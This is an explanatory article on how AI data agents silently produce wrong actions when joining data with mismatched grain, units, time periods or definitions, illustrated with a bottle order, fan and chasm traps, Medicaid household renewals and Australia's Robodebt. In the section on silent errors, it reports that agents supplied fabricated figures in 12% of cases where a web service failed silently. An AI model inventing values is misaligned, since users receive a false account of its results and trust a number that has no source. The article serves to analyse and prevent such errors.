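# Mismatched time periods, units, definitions and levels of detail in data that AI agents combine before acting

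## How data that look compatible produce a wrong action

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools such as a database, a Python interpreter or an ordering system, uses what they return to choose the next call, and finally acts on the result. Much of this work is combining data. A sales figure may come from a company's own database, a delivery figure from a supplier's spreadsheet and a price from a web service. Two sources are mismatched if they differ in level of detail, time period, unit or definition, so that their values can't be compared directly. The software will usually compute with the values anyway, and the wrong result can look normal.

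Large companies already use agents of this kind routinely. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) cites Uber's QueryGPT, which handles over 1.2 million queries a month. Anthropic (2026) reports that its model Claude answers 95% of the company's business analytics queries, with about 95% accuracy.

### Tables, keys and joins

Each row of a table describes one thing, such as a product, and the columns hold its properties, such as name, price and pack size. The grain of a table is what one row stands for. It can be coarse (one row per store and year) or fine (one row per item on each receipt), and two tables about the same business often have different grains.

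A key is a column, or a set of columns, whose value identifies a row, such as a product number. To combine two tables by key, the agent writes a query, usually in the database language SQL, that matches their rows wherever a shared column holds the same value. This operation is a join, and the shared column is the join key. If the shop's sales table has 240 in the row for product 17, and the supplier's table has 80 in its row for product 17, the join produces a single row containing 17, 240 and 80, as though someone had recorded the two numbers together.

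Keys from different systems do not always match. Ma and colleagues interviewed six enterprises that were building data agents and learned that different databases may format the same entity's identifier differently. Their benchmark of 104 questions over 17 datasets includes such mismatches. For example, a book is bid_123 in one table and bref_123 in another, so a join on the raw values matches nothing. Where no reliable shared key exists, the agent has to use names, addresses or dates to decide which records belong together, which statisticians call record linkage.

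### Where each mismatch enters

Ma and colleagues show how much work a short request can involve with the example of a sales analyst who asks an agent which leads from last quarter deserve a follow-up. The agent has to find the lead records in one system, match them with call transcripts in another, classify what each lead wanted and know what makes a lead worth pursuing. In most such tasks, the agent finds sources, interprets their columns, links the records, computes, and then acts or reports.

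An error in choosing sources carries through to every later step. In one case from *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, the agent left out two required sources and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. The resulting sample was biased and missing nearly a quarter of the data. Tables can also look alike but cover different users. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, quote an employee who spends "tons of time" telling similar tables apart, since some include logged-out users and some don't. An agent that picks one of those tables also picks a definition of "user", even if it doesn't detect this.

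Mismatches in unit, time period and definition mostly arise when the agent decides what the values in a column mean. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a clinical query that selects patients by date of visit when the question concerns date of diagnosis. Both columns hold dates for the right patients. *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems* (2026) describes an agent, built on the now old model GPT-4o, that had to count "reportable incidents". An institution's rules define that term, but the agent instead used a severity threshold it had inferred from the data.

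Differences in level of detail cause errors when tables are joined. If one table has a row per product and the other a row per delivery, the join repeats the product's figures beside every delivery, and a later sum counts them several times (a fan trap). *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler case, in which an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side and merged them without any condition for pairing the rows. The merge paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other, producing a table of 25 well-formed rows.

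An agent can also mishandle the level of detail and the time period when it does the arithmetic. A warehouse that records its stock every day has one row per product and day. Adding up the stock column over all days gives a meaningless total, because most of Monday's bottles are still there on Tuesday and are counted again. In the tests in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026), models without a document explaining the data often made this mistake and got values roughly 1,000 times too high. The final step then involves another system, for orders or payments, which has its own units and periods.

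The step that causes the most errors seems to depend on the setting. Ma and colleagues attribute 90% of the wrong answers in their benchmark to bad planning or faulty implementation, and few to the selection of the wrong data. At Anthropic, however, by far the most common failure is that an agent cannot map a concept such as "revenue for product X" to the one correct table, column and definition. The amount of data the agent has to search probably explains much of the difference. Fifteen of the benchmark's 17 data collections have six tables or fewer, whereas a company's data can have millions of fields, including dozens that could plausibly represent "revenue".

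### The bottle order

A shop sells 240 bottles of a drink each week. The supplier's file lists 80 for the same product. The shop's agent, whose task is to keep the shelves full, joins the two tables on the product number and subtracts 80 from 240. It concludes the shop is 160 short and enters 160 in the supplier's ordering system.

But the supplier counts in cases of 12 and plans by the month. The 80 meant 80 cases a month, which is 960 bottles, enough for four weeks. The comparison the agent needed, with a month taken as four weeks, was this:

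weekly supply = 80 cases × 12 bottles ÷ 4 weeks = 240 bottles

weekly shortage = 240 − 240 = 0

The supply already met demand. The ordering system also counts in cases, so the shop receives 160 × 12 = 1,920 more bottles, eight weeks' worth of sales.

The agent made three mistakes. Ignoring the case size made the supply look 12 times too small, and ignoring the month made it look four times too large. These two errors partly cancelled, so the agent worked with a weekly supply of 80 bottles instead of 240. The wrong figure was believable because a supplier might well cover only a third of demand. The third and most expensive mistake was entering 160, which the agent took to be a number of bottles, in a field for cases. If it had converted the bottles to cases at that point, it would have ordered 14 cases, which would have only slightly crowded the shop's storeroom.

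Even the corrected sum requires knowing what the supplier means by a month. If it means calendar months, which average about 4.33 weeks, 960 bottles a month is about 222 a week, and the shop really is short by about 18 bottles a week.

The example contains a mismatch of units and a mismatch of time periods. Small changes to the supplier's file would produce the other two kinds. The level of detail would differ if the file had one row for each of two warehouses. The join would then repeat the shop's 240 in both rows, and summing them would give weekly sales of 480. The definitions would differ if the 80 meant cases the supplier had promised but the agent read it as cases already shipped, even if the agent had the unit and month right.

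The same mistake happens in ordinary shop orders, where the number is right but the unit is wrong. BBC's *Orkney shop orders more Easter eggs than population* reports that a shop on the Orkney island of Sanday needed 80 Easter eggs but ordered 80 cases, leaving it with 720 eggs on an island of about 500 people. Rowe's *Orkney Islands overflowing with 'mountain' of bananas* reports that the Tesco in Kirkwall, also in Orkney, meant to order 380 kilograms of bananas, but an apparent "system glitch" turned this into 380 boxes, or around 38,000 bananas.

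### Why nothing fails

Databases check only the form of the data they store and compute. Every column has a type, such as number, date or text, and trying to subtract a word from a number stops the program with an error message. The columns with 240 and 80 in them both hold numbers, so the database allows the subtraction, and the result, 160, is an unremarkable size for an order.

The information needed to interpret a value is often missing from the column that holds it. Madnick (1995), in *From VLDB to VMLDB (Very MANY Large Data Bases)*, imagined asking a database for the price of an item and getting the answer "23". Regular users of that database know whether the price is in dollars, in single units or thousands, for one item or a batch, and with or without tax. Anyone else gets only the number, and in Madnick's phrase "the context gets left behind". Liu (2012), in *Shadow Theory*, traces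 the difficulty to the relational model, which most business databases use. The model has no mechanism to make designers state explicitly what the data mean, or to prevent a single column from holding values with different meanings.

This produces a silent error, which is a plausible wrong result that arrives without an exception, a warning or a caveat. Unlike a silent error, a crash is visible, so somebody can repair the cause. Silent errors are also the more common way for these agents to fail. Yan and colleagues studied DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly verifies its own plans, and examined 580 runs that scored zero on one of three benchmarks. In 405 of those runs (69.8%), or 38% of all 1,054 tasks, the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result. Silent errors are also common outside data analysis. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) sorted user complaints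 about four agent tools, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and silent errors were the largest group of symptoms, with 108 reports. Users can only report what they notice, so that count is more likely too low than too high.

The bottle order differs from a typing error, such as a clerk entering 800 for 80, because both files are correct and neither has an entry to fix. Madnick found a real case in two financial databases, one from Toronto and one from London, that listed the same net income and sales for Honda. One gave the company's return on equity as 0.11 and the other as 19.57. Part of the gap is scale, since the first figure is a fraction and the second a percentage, but 11% and nearly 20% are still far apart. The rest arose because the two providers calculated "return" and "equity" by different accounting conventions, and each figure was correct under its own.

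Unlike the 240 and the 80, which both lead back to real rows, an invented value has no source. In the experiments of *SilentProbe* (2026), which studied web services that fail without an error message, agents supplied a fabricated figure in 12% of the cases where such a failure had occurred. A database normally rejects a query for an invented column name, which causes a crash. A web service, however, may accept a misspelled or invented name, and the result can be a silent error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested 15 public research services, and 11 of them gave a successful-looking reply to at least one plausible mistake, for instance by ignoring a filter with the wrong name.

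### An old problem in database research

Database researchers call the underlying problem semantic heterogeneity, meaning that separately designed sources represent the same thing in different ways. *Stratified Data Integration* (Giunchiglia, Zamboni and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of one car, identified by its number plate, whose speed is 150 in one dataset, 158 in another and 155.0 in a third.

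Research on this problem goes back to the 1980s. *A Metadata Approach to Resolving Semantic Conflicts* (Siegel and Madnick, 1991) describes a table of share prices in which a query for a Spanish telecom share returned 1107.25. This was a "nominal" price in pesetas, while the IBM price in the same column was the latest trade price in dollars. Siegel and Madnick proposed storing rules about the meaning of each column, which software could compare with the requirements of the program requesting the data. They also worried that a source might later change its currency.

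In May 2003, 25 senior researchers met in Lowell, Massachusetts, to discuss database research. In the resulting report, *The Lowell Database Research Self Assessment*, Abiteboul, Agrawal, Bernstein and colleagues (2003) observed that two databases designed by different people will never be identical. One might record net salaries in euros, including a lunch allowance, while another records gross salaries in dollars. The same person might also be listed as Samuel Clemens in one and Mark Twain in the other. Companies had coped by converting their data into a common format and loading them into a central warehouse, so someone could resolve these differences in advance. The group expected this approach to fail on the internet, because programs would have to combine perhaps millions of sources each time someone asked a question. They wrote that a solution that worked at that scale "remains elusive".

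### When an agent does the combining

Agents now combine data like this on the spot, when the people who know its unwritten conventions may not be present. Madnick remarked that people, information and context used to be in the same place. The cash managers of a New York bank, for example, all read their figures the same way, so leaving the conventions unwritten did no harm. An analyst who has ordered from the same supplier for years knows about the cases of 12. An analyst who doesn't know can ask, though getting an answer is not always quick. To find out what the two Honda figures meant, Madnick's team went from customer support to data experts to headquarters, and learned that one provider had bought some of its data elsewhere and didn't know how those figures were calculated.

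An agent knows what its tools and documents give it, which can be more than an analyst has in mind. Xu and colleagues let OpenAI's agent search the code that produces each table, because the code contains assumptions that column names leave out. Their agent also investigates when an intermediate result looks wrong, such as when a join returns zero rows. That would catch the book identifiers that fail to match, but it might not catch the problem with the bottles, since 160 doesn't look wrong.

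The people who receive the answers have also changed. Anthropic says that people who put questions to its agents often cannot judge whether the result is correct, and that the failure its safeguards do not fully catch is a plausible wrong answer that everyone accepts. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) argues that AI makes an existing error, applying statistical methods to unsuitable data, more frequent and harder to see because running the analysis no longer takes any technical skill. The same argument applies to joins, since an analyst who writes the query by hand has to look at the columns, though they may still overlook the unit.

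Some agents act on their answers. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a Stockholm café with human baristas where the startup Andon Labs has put an agent nicknamed Mona in charge, including of ordering supplies. According to the company's account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona bought 120 eggs in its first week of stocking up, although the café has no stove. A mismatch of units did not cause this mistake, and the baristas could spot it at once because the eggs were in front of them. An analyst's figure of 160 would have gone into a report, where the shop's manager might have questioned a shortage when the storeroom was full. When an agent places the order itself, people may not see the number until the 160 cases are delivered.

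## Joining tables whose rows stand for different things

An agent has to know the grain of both tables, meaning what one row in each stands for, before it joins them. Otherwise it may count the shop's 240 bottles once for each of the supplier's warehouses. The term "grain" comes from dimensional modelling, a method associated with Ralph Kimball. Companies have used this method since the 1990s to design data warehouses, the databases where they collect figures for analysis.

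### What a row stands for

A data warehouse keeps its measurements in fact tables. The Kimball Group advises designers to declare early on the grain of each fact table, meaning what one row stands for. A row might stand for one boarding pass, or for the weekly stock count of one product in one store. Failing to declare the grain was by far the most common error in the thousands of student designs the firm looked at.

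The declaration of what a row stands for should name something in the business, such as one line of a doctor's bill. A list of columns isn't enough, because different columns can identify the same row. A bill line might have a unique combination of date, doctor, patient and procedure, but the bill number and line number would identify it just as well. The declaration also determines which figures belong in the table. If each row is one bill line, the table should include the amount billed for that line but not the total billed to the patient so far this year, because adding up that total over several lines gives a meaningless number.

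Karayannidis (2026), in *Grain Theory*, turns this advice into mathematics. A set of columns G is a grain of a table R if it meets two conditions:

- Each value of G corresponds to exactly one possible row of R, and the other way round.
- No smaller selection of G's columns has this property.

For a table of customers with an ID, a name and an email address, the grain is the ID. The ID and name together also identify a customer, but the name is unnecessary. In an ordinary table, a grain is what database theory calls a candidate key, but the new definition also covers nested documents and data streams, which candidate keys don't. The grain depends on the table's design, not on the rows it currently holds. If a table has only one row, for example, every column identifies that row, but a row added later could repeat some of its values.

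Some grains are more informative than others. A serial number or the combination of station and time may identify a weather reading. Either works as a key, but an agent can learn what the reading is about only from the station and time.

### The fan trap

Karayannidis's main example has two sales tables. The first has one row per customer, channel and date, and records revenue. The second has one row per customer, product and date, and records units sold. A user wants both figures per customer and date.

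Suppose a customer spends 60 online and 40 in the shop on one day, and buys 1, 2 and 3 units of three products. A join on customer and date pairs every channel with every product:

| Channel | Revenue | Product | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 60 | A | 1 |
| Online | 60 | B | 2 |
| Online | 60 | C | 3 |
| Shop | 40 | A | 1 |
| Shop | 40 | B | 2 |
| Shop | 40 | C | 3 |
| **Sum** | **300** | | **12** |

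The correct totals are 100 and 6. In general, if a customer and date have m rows in the first table and n in the second, the join produces m × n rows, which multiplies the first table's total by n and the second's by m.

Because the two factors differ, dividing one total by the other doesn't cancel the error, and revenue per unit comes out at 25 instead of about 16.67. The factors also differ between customers. A customer who spends 200 on a single product through a single channel keeps the correct total of 200 but ranks below the first customer, who appears to have spent 300. An agent that gives a discount to the biggest spender would pick the wrong customer.

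The same query gives correct answers when each customer has one channel and one product per day, so it can pass a test on a small sample. Software that compares row counts before and after a join would also miss the problem on such a sample, though it would detect the increase in rows here.

Adding up only the distinct values gives the wrong total when two separate amounts are equal. It gives the right revenue in this example, since 60 + 40 = 100, but if both channels had brought in 50, the sum would be 50 instead of 100.

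### Finding the trap before running the query

Karayannidis's rule computes the grain of a join from the grains of the two tables and the join key:

G[Res] = G[R1] ∪ (G[R2] − join key)

The result's grain has all the columns of the first table's grain, plus any columns of the second table's grain that are not in the join key. For the two sales tables this gives:

G[Res] = {customer, channel, date} ∪ ({customer, product, date} − {customer, date})

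G[Res] = {customer, channel, date, product}

The joined table's grain is finer than that of either input, so a revenue row for one customer, channel and date can appear several times, once for each product. Karayannidis defines a fan trap as a join whose result has a strictly finer grain than at least one of its inputs. An agent can detect a fan trap without reading any data.

The rule requires the table whose grain contains fewer of the join columns to go first. Otherwise, the answer may include an unnecessary column. The rule also requires that, outside the join key, neither table's grain determines columns in the other's. If the designers have recorded further dependencies, for example that the store and season together determine the discount, a second step removes the columns that those dependencies make redundant.

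Sometimes the user needs a join to repeat values. Huang, Damalapati and Wu (2023), in *Aggregation Consistency Errors in Semantic Layers and How to Avoid Them*, describe a small retailer with a table of item prices and a table of purchases. Joining the two repeats an item's price for each purchase, and total revenue would be wrong without that repetition. The retailer also pays 500 for a Google ad and 600 for a Facebook ad. Two users saw the first and one saw the second, so joining the costs to the views and adding them up gives a total cost of 1,600 instead of 1,100. Comparing the tables' grains would flag both joins and show the agent which table's values repeat, but the agent would still have to work out whether a total should count them once or once per match.

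### Checking a whole pipeline

Real analyses chain many operations, and Karayannidis's procedure CalcG computes the grain after each one in turn. Someone first declares the grain of each source table and of the intended result. Filtering rows or adding a calculated column leaves the grain unchanged. Grouping sets it to the grain of the grouping columns, and the rule above gives the grain after a join. If columns are removed and the remaining ones no longer identify each row, CalcG flags the operation.

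That last check matters because the join rule assumes every table has one row per value of its grain. If a query drops the line number from a table of order lines, several rows per order remain. A later join on the order number would multiply them, and the rule would not detect the error.

At the end, CalcG compares the grain it has computed with the one the designer declared. If the computed grain is finer, the result contains duplicates. If it is coarser, the result has lost detail that no later operation can restore. Two grains can also differ without either being finer, as when the result gives sales by customer and product but the user wanted them by customer and date. The check takes time proportional to the length of the pipeline, regardless of the amount of data, so it is free even in a warehouse that charges by the volume of data a query reads.

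The final comparison alone would not catch the error in the sales example. The query ends by grouping the six rows by customer and date, which is the grain the user asked for, but the totals are still 300 and 12. The error is visible only at the join, so an agent should run the fan-trap test at every join. This adds almost no work because CalcG has already computed the grains there.

Karayannidis formalised the theory in the proof checker Lean, with 356 machine-checked theorems and lemmas, and tested the join rule against the database PostgreSQL. The mathematics is therefore well supported, but it is harder to tell whether the declarations it starts from are correct.

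A fan trap can be fixed by aggregating each table to the intended grain before joining. The revenue table then has one row for this customer and date, with a total of 100, and the product table has one row, with a total of 6. The join pairs them once, so both totals are correct, but the result no longer shows channels or products. Huang and colleagues add that aggregating first causes errors over longer chains of joins, since an average of averages generally differs from the overall average.

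### What the column names leave out

No procedure can work out the intended grain from the columns alone, because the same columns can stand for different things. Database catalogues often lack the necessary keys, and Karayannidis points out that warehouses such as Snowflake and Databricks let designers declare keys but don't enforce them. An agent can test a declared grain by counting duplicates, which may show that the declared grain is wrong but can't show which grain is right.

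Karayannidis describes a real, anonymized case in which engineers wrongly declared what each row stood for. Each day a source system sent the complete current state of every order. If a customer removed a product, its line stopped appearing. The engineers treated each line as having its own history and kept the latest version of every line. If an order had products 1 and 2 on the first day and only product 2 on the next, the result still listed product 1 as active. The versions belonged to the order as a whole, so the engineers should have kept only the lines in each order's latest extract. An agent that filled orders from the faulty data would have shipped products that customers had removed.

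Joins can also lose rows. An inner join, the usual kind, drops any row that has no match in the other table, and a chain of inner joins can lose data at each step, a problem called a chasm trap. In Huang and colleagues' retailer example, Joe bought an item for 20 and Mary bought items for 20 and 30. Mary's purchase for 30 has no payment method on record, so a query that also joins the payment table drops it and returns revenue of 40 instead of 70. An outer join, which keeps unmatched rows, restores the 30. It can't recover the revenue from another of Mary's purchases, because that item is missing from the price table.

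Karayannidis's method can identify chains of joins where rows could go missing, but it can't determine whether any do, because that depends on the data and grain theory uses only the design of the tables. The suggested precautions are outer joins, or a placeholder record such as "unknown" that unmatched rows can point to.

### Which figures can be added up

The broader theory of when totals are correct is called summarizability. A figure is summarizable if combining its detailed values gives the true value at a coarser level. Researchers usually require three things. Each item must belong to at least one group, or the total omits it, and to no more than one, or the total counts it twice. The figure must also suit the calculation. Adding up people's ages, for instance, is pointless even if every person appears exactly once.

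Fan traps produce the double counting that the first condition rules out, and chasm traps produce the omissions that the second rules out. The third condition can fail without any join, as when an agent adds up daily stock levels. For this condition the Kimball Group sorts figures into additive ones, which a user can sum over everything, semi-additive ones, which a user can sum over some things, and non-additive ones. Applied to a chain of shops, the distinction looks like this:

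| Figure | Sum over products? | Sum over shops? | Sum over days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Units in stock | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of different customers | No | No | No |
| Profit margin | No | No | No |

Customer counts can't simply be added across rows, because the same person can appear in several. If 20 people bought bread and 30 bought milk, the number who bought at least one of them could be anything from 30 to 50. The agent has to go back to the individual receipts to find the exact number.

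For ratios such as profit margin, the Kimball Group advises storing the components, adding them up, and dividing last. If one shop makes a profit of 10 on sales of 100 and another makes 90 on sales of 300, the overall margin is 100 ÷ 400, or 25%. Averaging the two shops' margins of 10% and 30% would give 20%.

Huang and colleagues consider summarizability too strict for everyday analysis. It rules out joins with missing matches, though an outer join can often handle these. It also rules out many-to-many joins, which marketing departments need because one user sees several ads and one ad reaches several users.

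### Sharing a value among its copies

The retailer wants to know how much revenue each ad brought in. Joe spent 20 and saw both ads, while Mary spent 50 and saw only Google's. A plain join credits each ad with all of Joe's 20, which raises the total from 70 to 90. Huang and colleagues correct for this in many-to-many joins by giving each copy of a value a weight, so that the weights of all its copies add up to 1.

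With equal weights, each of Joe's two ad views gets 0.5 and Mary's single view gets 1:

Google = 20 × 0.5 + 50 × 1 = 60

Facebook = 20 × 0.5 = 10

The total is 70 again, and it will be for any choice of weights that adds up to 1 for each user. That gives an agent a simple test, since the sum over all ads must equal the revenue before the join. The test does not show that the split is right, however. Tableau, a widely used analysis program, produced different figures from the same data:

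| Method | Google | Facebook | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain join | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Equal weights | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Tableau | 50 | 20 | 70 |

Tableau's result in effect gives Facebook all the credit for Joe, and the program made this choice without notifying the user. It also got the simpler question of total revenue wrong, returning 85 because it left out the purchases and added up the price list. None of the five analysis tools that Huang and colleagues surveyed let users control how credit is split. Two did not support the question, and the other three removed duplicates by their own rules.

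The right weights depend on what the retailer believes about advertising. One analyst may credit only the last ad a customer saw and another may credit all of them equally, so Huang and colleagues want the analyst to choose the weights and see their effect. Because the data can't show which weights are right, an agent that controls the advertising budget would have to either ask someone or adopt a rule and state it.

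### How often generated queries go wrong this way

Queries with totals and groups were already difficult for language models a few years ago. *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (2023) found that these queries produced the most challenging type of error for its system, which translated questions into database queries. Five of the 20 databases in the test accounted for over 70% of all errors. The designers of those five had not declared keys and had named columns inconsistently. This fits Karayannidis's view that software needs a declared grain, though the confusing names probably also explain some of the errors.

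Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, give a rough estimate of how common the problem is. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, 500 questions about a standard eight-table test database in an Oracle system. Their software supplied the correct table and column names and checked the generated queries against them. The model answered 313 questions correctly. Of the other queries, 13 failed with an error message and 174 ran normally but returned the wrong result.

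Mishra and colleagues estimate that 60–70% of those 174 had the wrong "aggregate scope", meaning that the query lacked a grouping column or computed its totals at the wrong grain. That is roughly 104 to 122 queries, or more than a fifth of all the questions. They based the range on inspecting outputs and did not report an exact count. The category also covers more than the fan trap, since a query can lack a grouping column without containing a join. The estimate therefore suggests only that grain errors were a leading cause of silent errors for this model, and current models may make far fewer of them.

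With correct column names, the model still answered only 41% of the complex questions correctly, compared with 96% of the simple ones. When a result differed from the reference answer, the software prompted the model to try again, but this repaired none of the 174 queries.

### Medicaid renewals by household

In 2023, many US states cancelled the health coverage of people who were still entitled to it, because their software decided renewals for whole households rather than for each person. The coverage came from Medicaid, which insures people with low incomes, and the related Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP). The software was conventional, with no AI agent, but it used the wrong level of detail and acted on the results automatically.

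States had resumed regular renewals after the end of a pandemic rule that kept people enrolled. Federal rules require a state to start with the data it already holds, such as wage records, and renew everyone those data show to be eligible. It may ask for more information only when it can't renew someone this way.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible, explained the difference in a letter to the states, *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023). In its example, Maria and her four-year-old child John have a household income of 200% of the federal poverty level, and the state's limit is 133% for adults and 210% for children. The state must therefore renew John's coverage at once and send Maria a form. If she doesn't return it, her coverage ends and John's continues. The faulty systems asked for information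 about the whole household and, if no form came back, cancelled everyone's coverage. Children were especially at risk of wrongly losing coverage, because their income limits are generally higher than their parents'.

It is correct to use the household's income for both Maria and John, just as it is correct for the retailer's join to repeat an item's price for every purchase. But the eligibility decision required one row per person, and the systems used one row per household. In CalcG's terms, the result was coarser than its target, so the household's eligibility replaced John's own. *Individual/household determinations*, a guide from the US Digital Service, whose engineers first identified the fault, lists several ways this happened. Some systems stored the relevant data only per case. In others, a flag on one person blocked the whole case, or the software applied the adult income limit to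 children.

In September 2023, CMS announced in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. Thirty states had reported the fault by then, a count that, according to CBS News, includes the District of Columbia. CMS required them to pause the affected cancellations unless they could ensure that no eligible person would lose coverage because of the fault. In a later bulletin, CMS gave all states until 31 December 2026 to comply with the federal renewal rules.

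## Time periods that do not line up, and averages used in place of detail

Level of detail applies to time as well as to people and products. Each value has a reference period, the span or moment it describes. A person's yearly income and their income in one fortnight can both be correct, but an agent that compares them can make serious errors because their reference periods differ. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-known example. The government spread people's yearly incomes evenly over fortnights, compared the result with their fortnightly benefit claims, and unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people.

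### How reference periods differ

The most obvious way time periods differ is in length. An agent can add up 26 fortnightly figures to get a yearly total, but it can't recover the fortnightly figures from that total. Dividing the total by 26 gives a usable estimate for each fortnight only if the figures are steady, as they may be for a supplier's regular deliveries.

Periods of equal length can also start on different dates. Australia's tax year runs from July to June. If a company earned 100 in the tax year 2024–25 and 140 in 2025–26, an agent might estimate its income for the calendar year 2025 by taking half of each, which gives 120. The true figure could be anything from 0 to 240, because each total might have come entirely from either half of its year. Some organisations name a fiscal year after the year it starts in and others after the year it ends in, so the same label can refer to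 different periods.

Some figures describe a moment and others describe a period. Economists call the first kind stocks and the second flows. An agent can work out how many bottles a shop should have left by taking Monday morning's count, adding deliveries and subtracting sales, but only if the delivery and sales records also start on Monday morning. If the sales file starts on Sunday, the agent subtracts the bottles sold that day, although they were already gone when the count was taken.

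A record may also have two dates, one for when something happened and one for when somebody entered it. Database researchers call these valid time and transaction time. If a fifth of a shop's sales reach the database a week late, the latest week's sales will always look 20% lower than they were. An agent that compares them with the previous week's will see a fall and might cut the next order.

Finally, publishers revise their figures. Suppose a statistics office first estimates last year's output at 100, later revises it to 104, and then publishes a first estimate of 103 for this year. Comparing the two first estimates gives growth of 3%, but comparing this year's first estimate with last year's revised figure gives a fall of about 1%, even if the definition of output hasn't changed. An agent can make a related mistake when it tests a trading rule on revised data, because the revisions contain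 information that nobody had at the time.

### Robodebt

Australian income support depends on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so that people who earn little or nothing in one fortnight get help then. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had the recipients' own fortnightly reports. The tax office had the amounts that employers said they had paid, and an employer could state the period simply as the whole financial year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the automated system combined the two:

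1. It took a person's income for the year from the tax office's data.
2. It divided this income evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the averaged income with what the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. Where the average was higher, it invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If they failed to do so, the department demanded back the benefit that the extra income would have ruled out.

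A royal commission, a public inquiry with wide powers, reported on the scheme in July 2023, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of its overview. The department had matched tax and benefit data for years, but it used discrepancies only to choose about 20,000 files a year for officers to check. The officers contacted recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for more precise figures. Robodebt instead started from 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years, and it could turn a discrepancy into a debt without anyone confirming it.

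A discrepancy proved little, because both sources could be correct, as with the supplier's 80 cases. Anyone who worked for part of the year and claimed benefits for the rest would have a discrepancy, since their tax record covered the whole year and their benefit reports covered only the fortnights when they claimed.

Replying did not always help. Some people logged on and confirmed the total because it was their true income for the year. Without warning them, the system then averaged the total over the employer's stated period, often the entire year, and raised a debt. Other people had moved house and never saw the letter, and the system averaged their income too. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

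Averaging someone's income can be reasonable when there is evidence that it was regular. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officers had occasionally used averaging before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement. But Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed government data for the commission, found that almost nobody on income support had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter. Whiteford writes in Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. A student may work full time in one part of a tax year and study in the other.

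Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. In the same year, the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones and found that just over 95% differed. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that the way income was assessed would not change. In a pilot that year, about 60% of people didn't respond. Human Services later defended averaging as a last resort, but it could have foreseen from the pilot that averaging would be the usual method.

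Robodebt is only partly an example of a silent error, because people inside and outside the government repeatedly pointed out the mistake. A tribunal ruled in March 2017 that averaging gave insufficient evidence for a debt. The department did not appeal but kept averaging. It added a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income, but that step brought in no new information about what people had earned in each fortnight. Between 2017–18 and 2019–20, the department still used averaging for roughly 52% to 66% of debts.

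The government's Solicitor-General advised against the practice in September 2019, and in November the government stopped raising debts based solely on averages. It closed the scheme in June 2020. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts, according to Mortgage Business. It had collected more than A$750 million of that from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

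In 2020, the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later made 57 recommendations, including that the departments document the assumptions and data sources behind measures of this kind and that outside experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions.

In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four other people and referred nobody for prosecution, partly because key admissions could not be used in criminal proceedings. In June, a court approved a further settlement. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action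 settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people would receive compensation exempt from tax and income tests. Parliament passed the exemption in September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

### Why averaging creates a false debt

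Suppose a person earns 2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. In the other 13 they earn nothing and claim a benefit of 500. The benefit falls by half of any income above 100 in a fortnight, until it reaches zero:

benefit = 500 − 0.5 × (income − 100), for incomes between 100 and 1,100

The person had no income in the fortnights when they claimed, so they were entitled to all 13 × 500 = 6,500 and owe nothing. Averaging gives a different answer:

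average income = 13 × 2,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000

benefit at that income = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 50

false debt = 13 × (500 − 50) = 5,850

Much of this error comes from timing. People claim benefits when they are out of work, so their income in those fortnights is usually below their yearly average. Even a simpler rule that cut the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned, with no threshold, would produce a false debt of 6,500, because it would give a benefit of 0 at an income of 1,000.

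The shape of the rule can cause a further error, even for someone who claims all year. Call the rule f and the incomes y₁ to yₙ. If f is a straight line, f(y) = a + by, then applying it to each income and averaging the results gives the same answer as applying it to the average income:

[f(y₁) + … + f(yₙ)] ÷ n = a + b × (y₁ + … + yₙ) ÷ n = f(average income)

If a rule is not linear in income, the average of its results generally differs from its result for the average income. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the results is at least as high if the rule's slope increases with income, and at most as high if the slope decreases.

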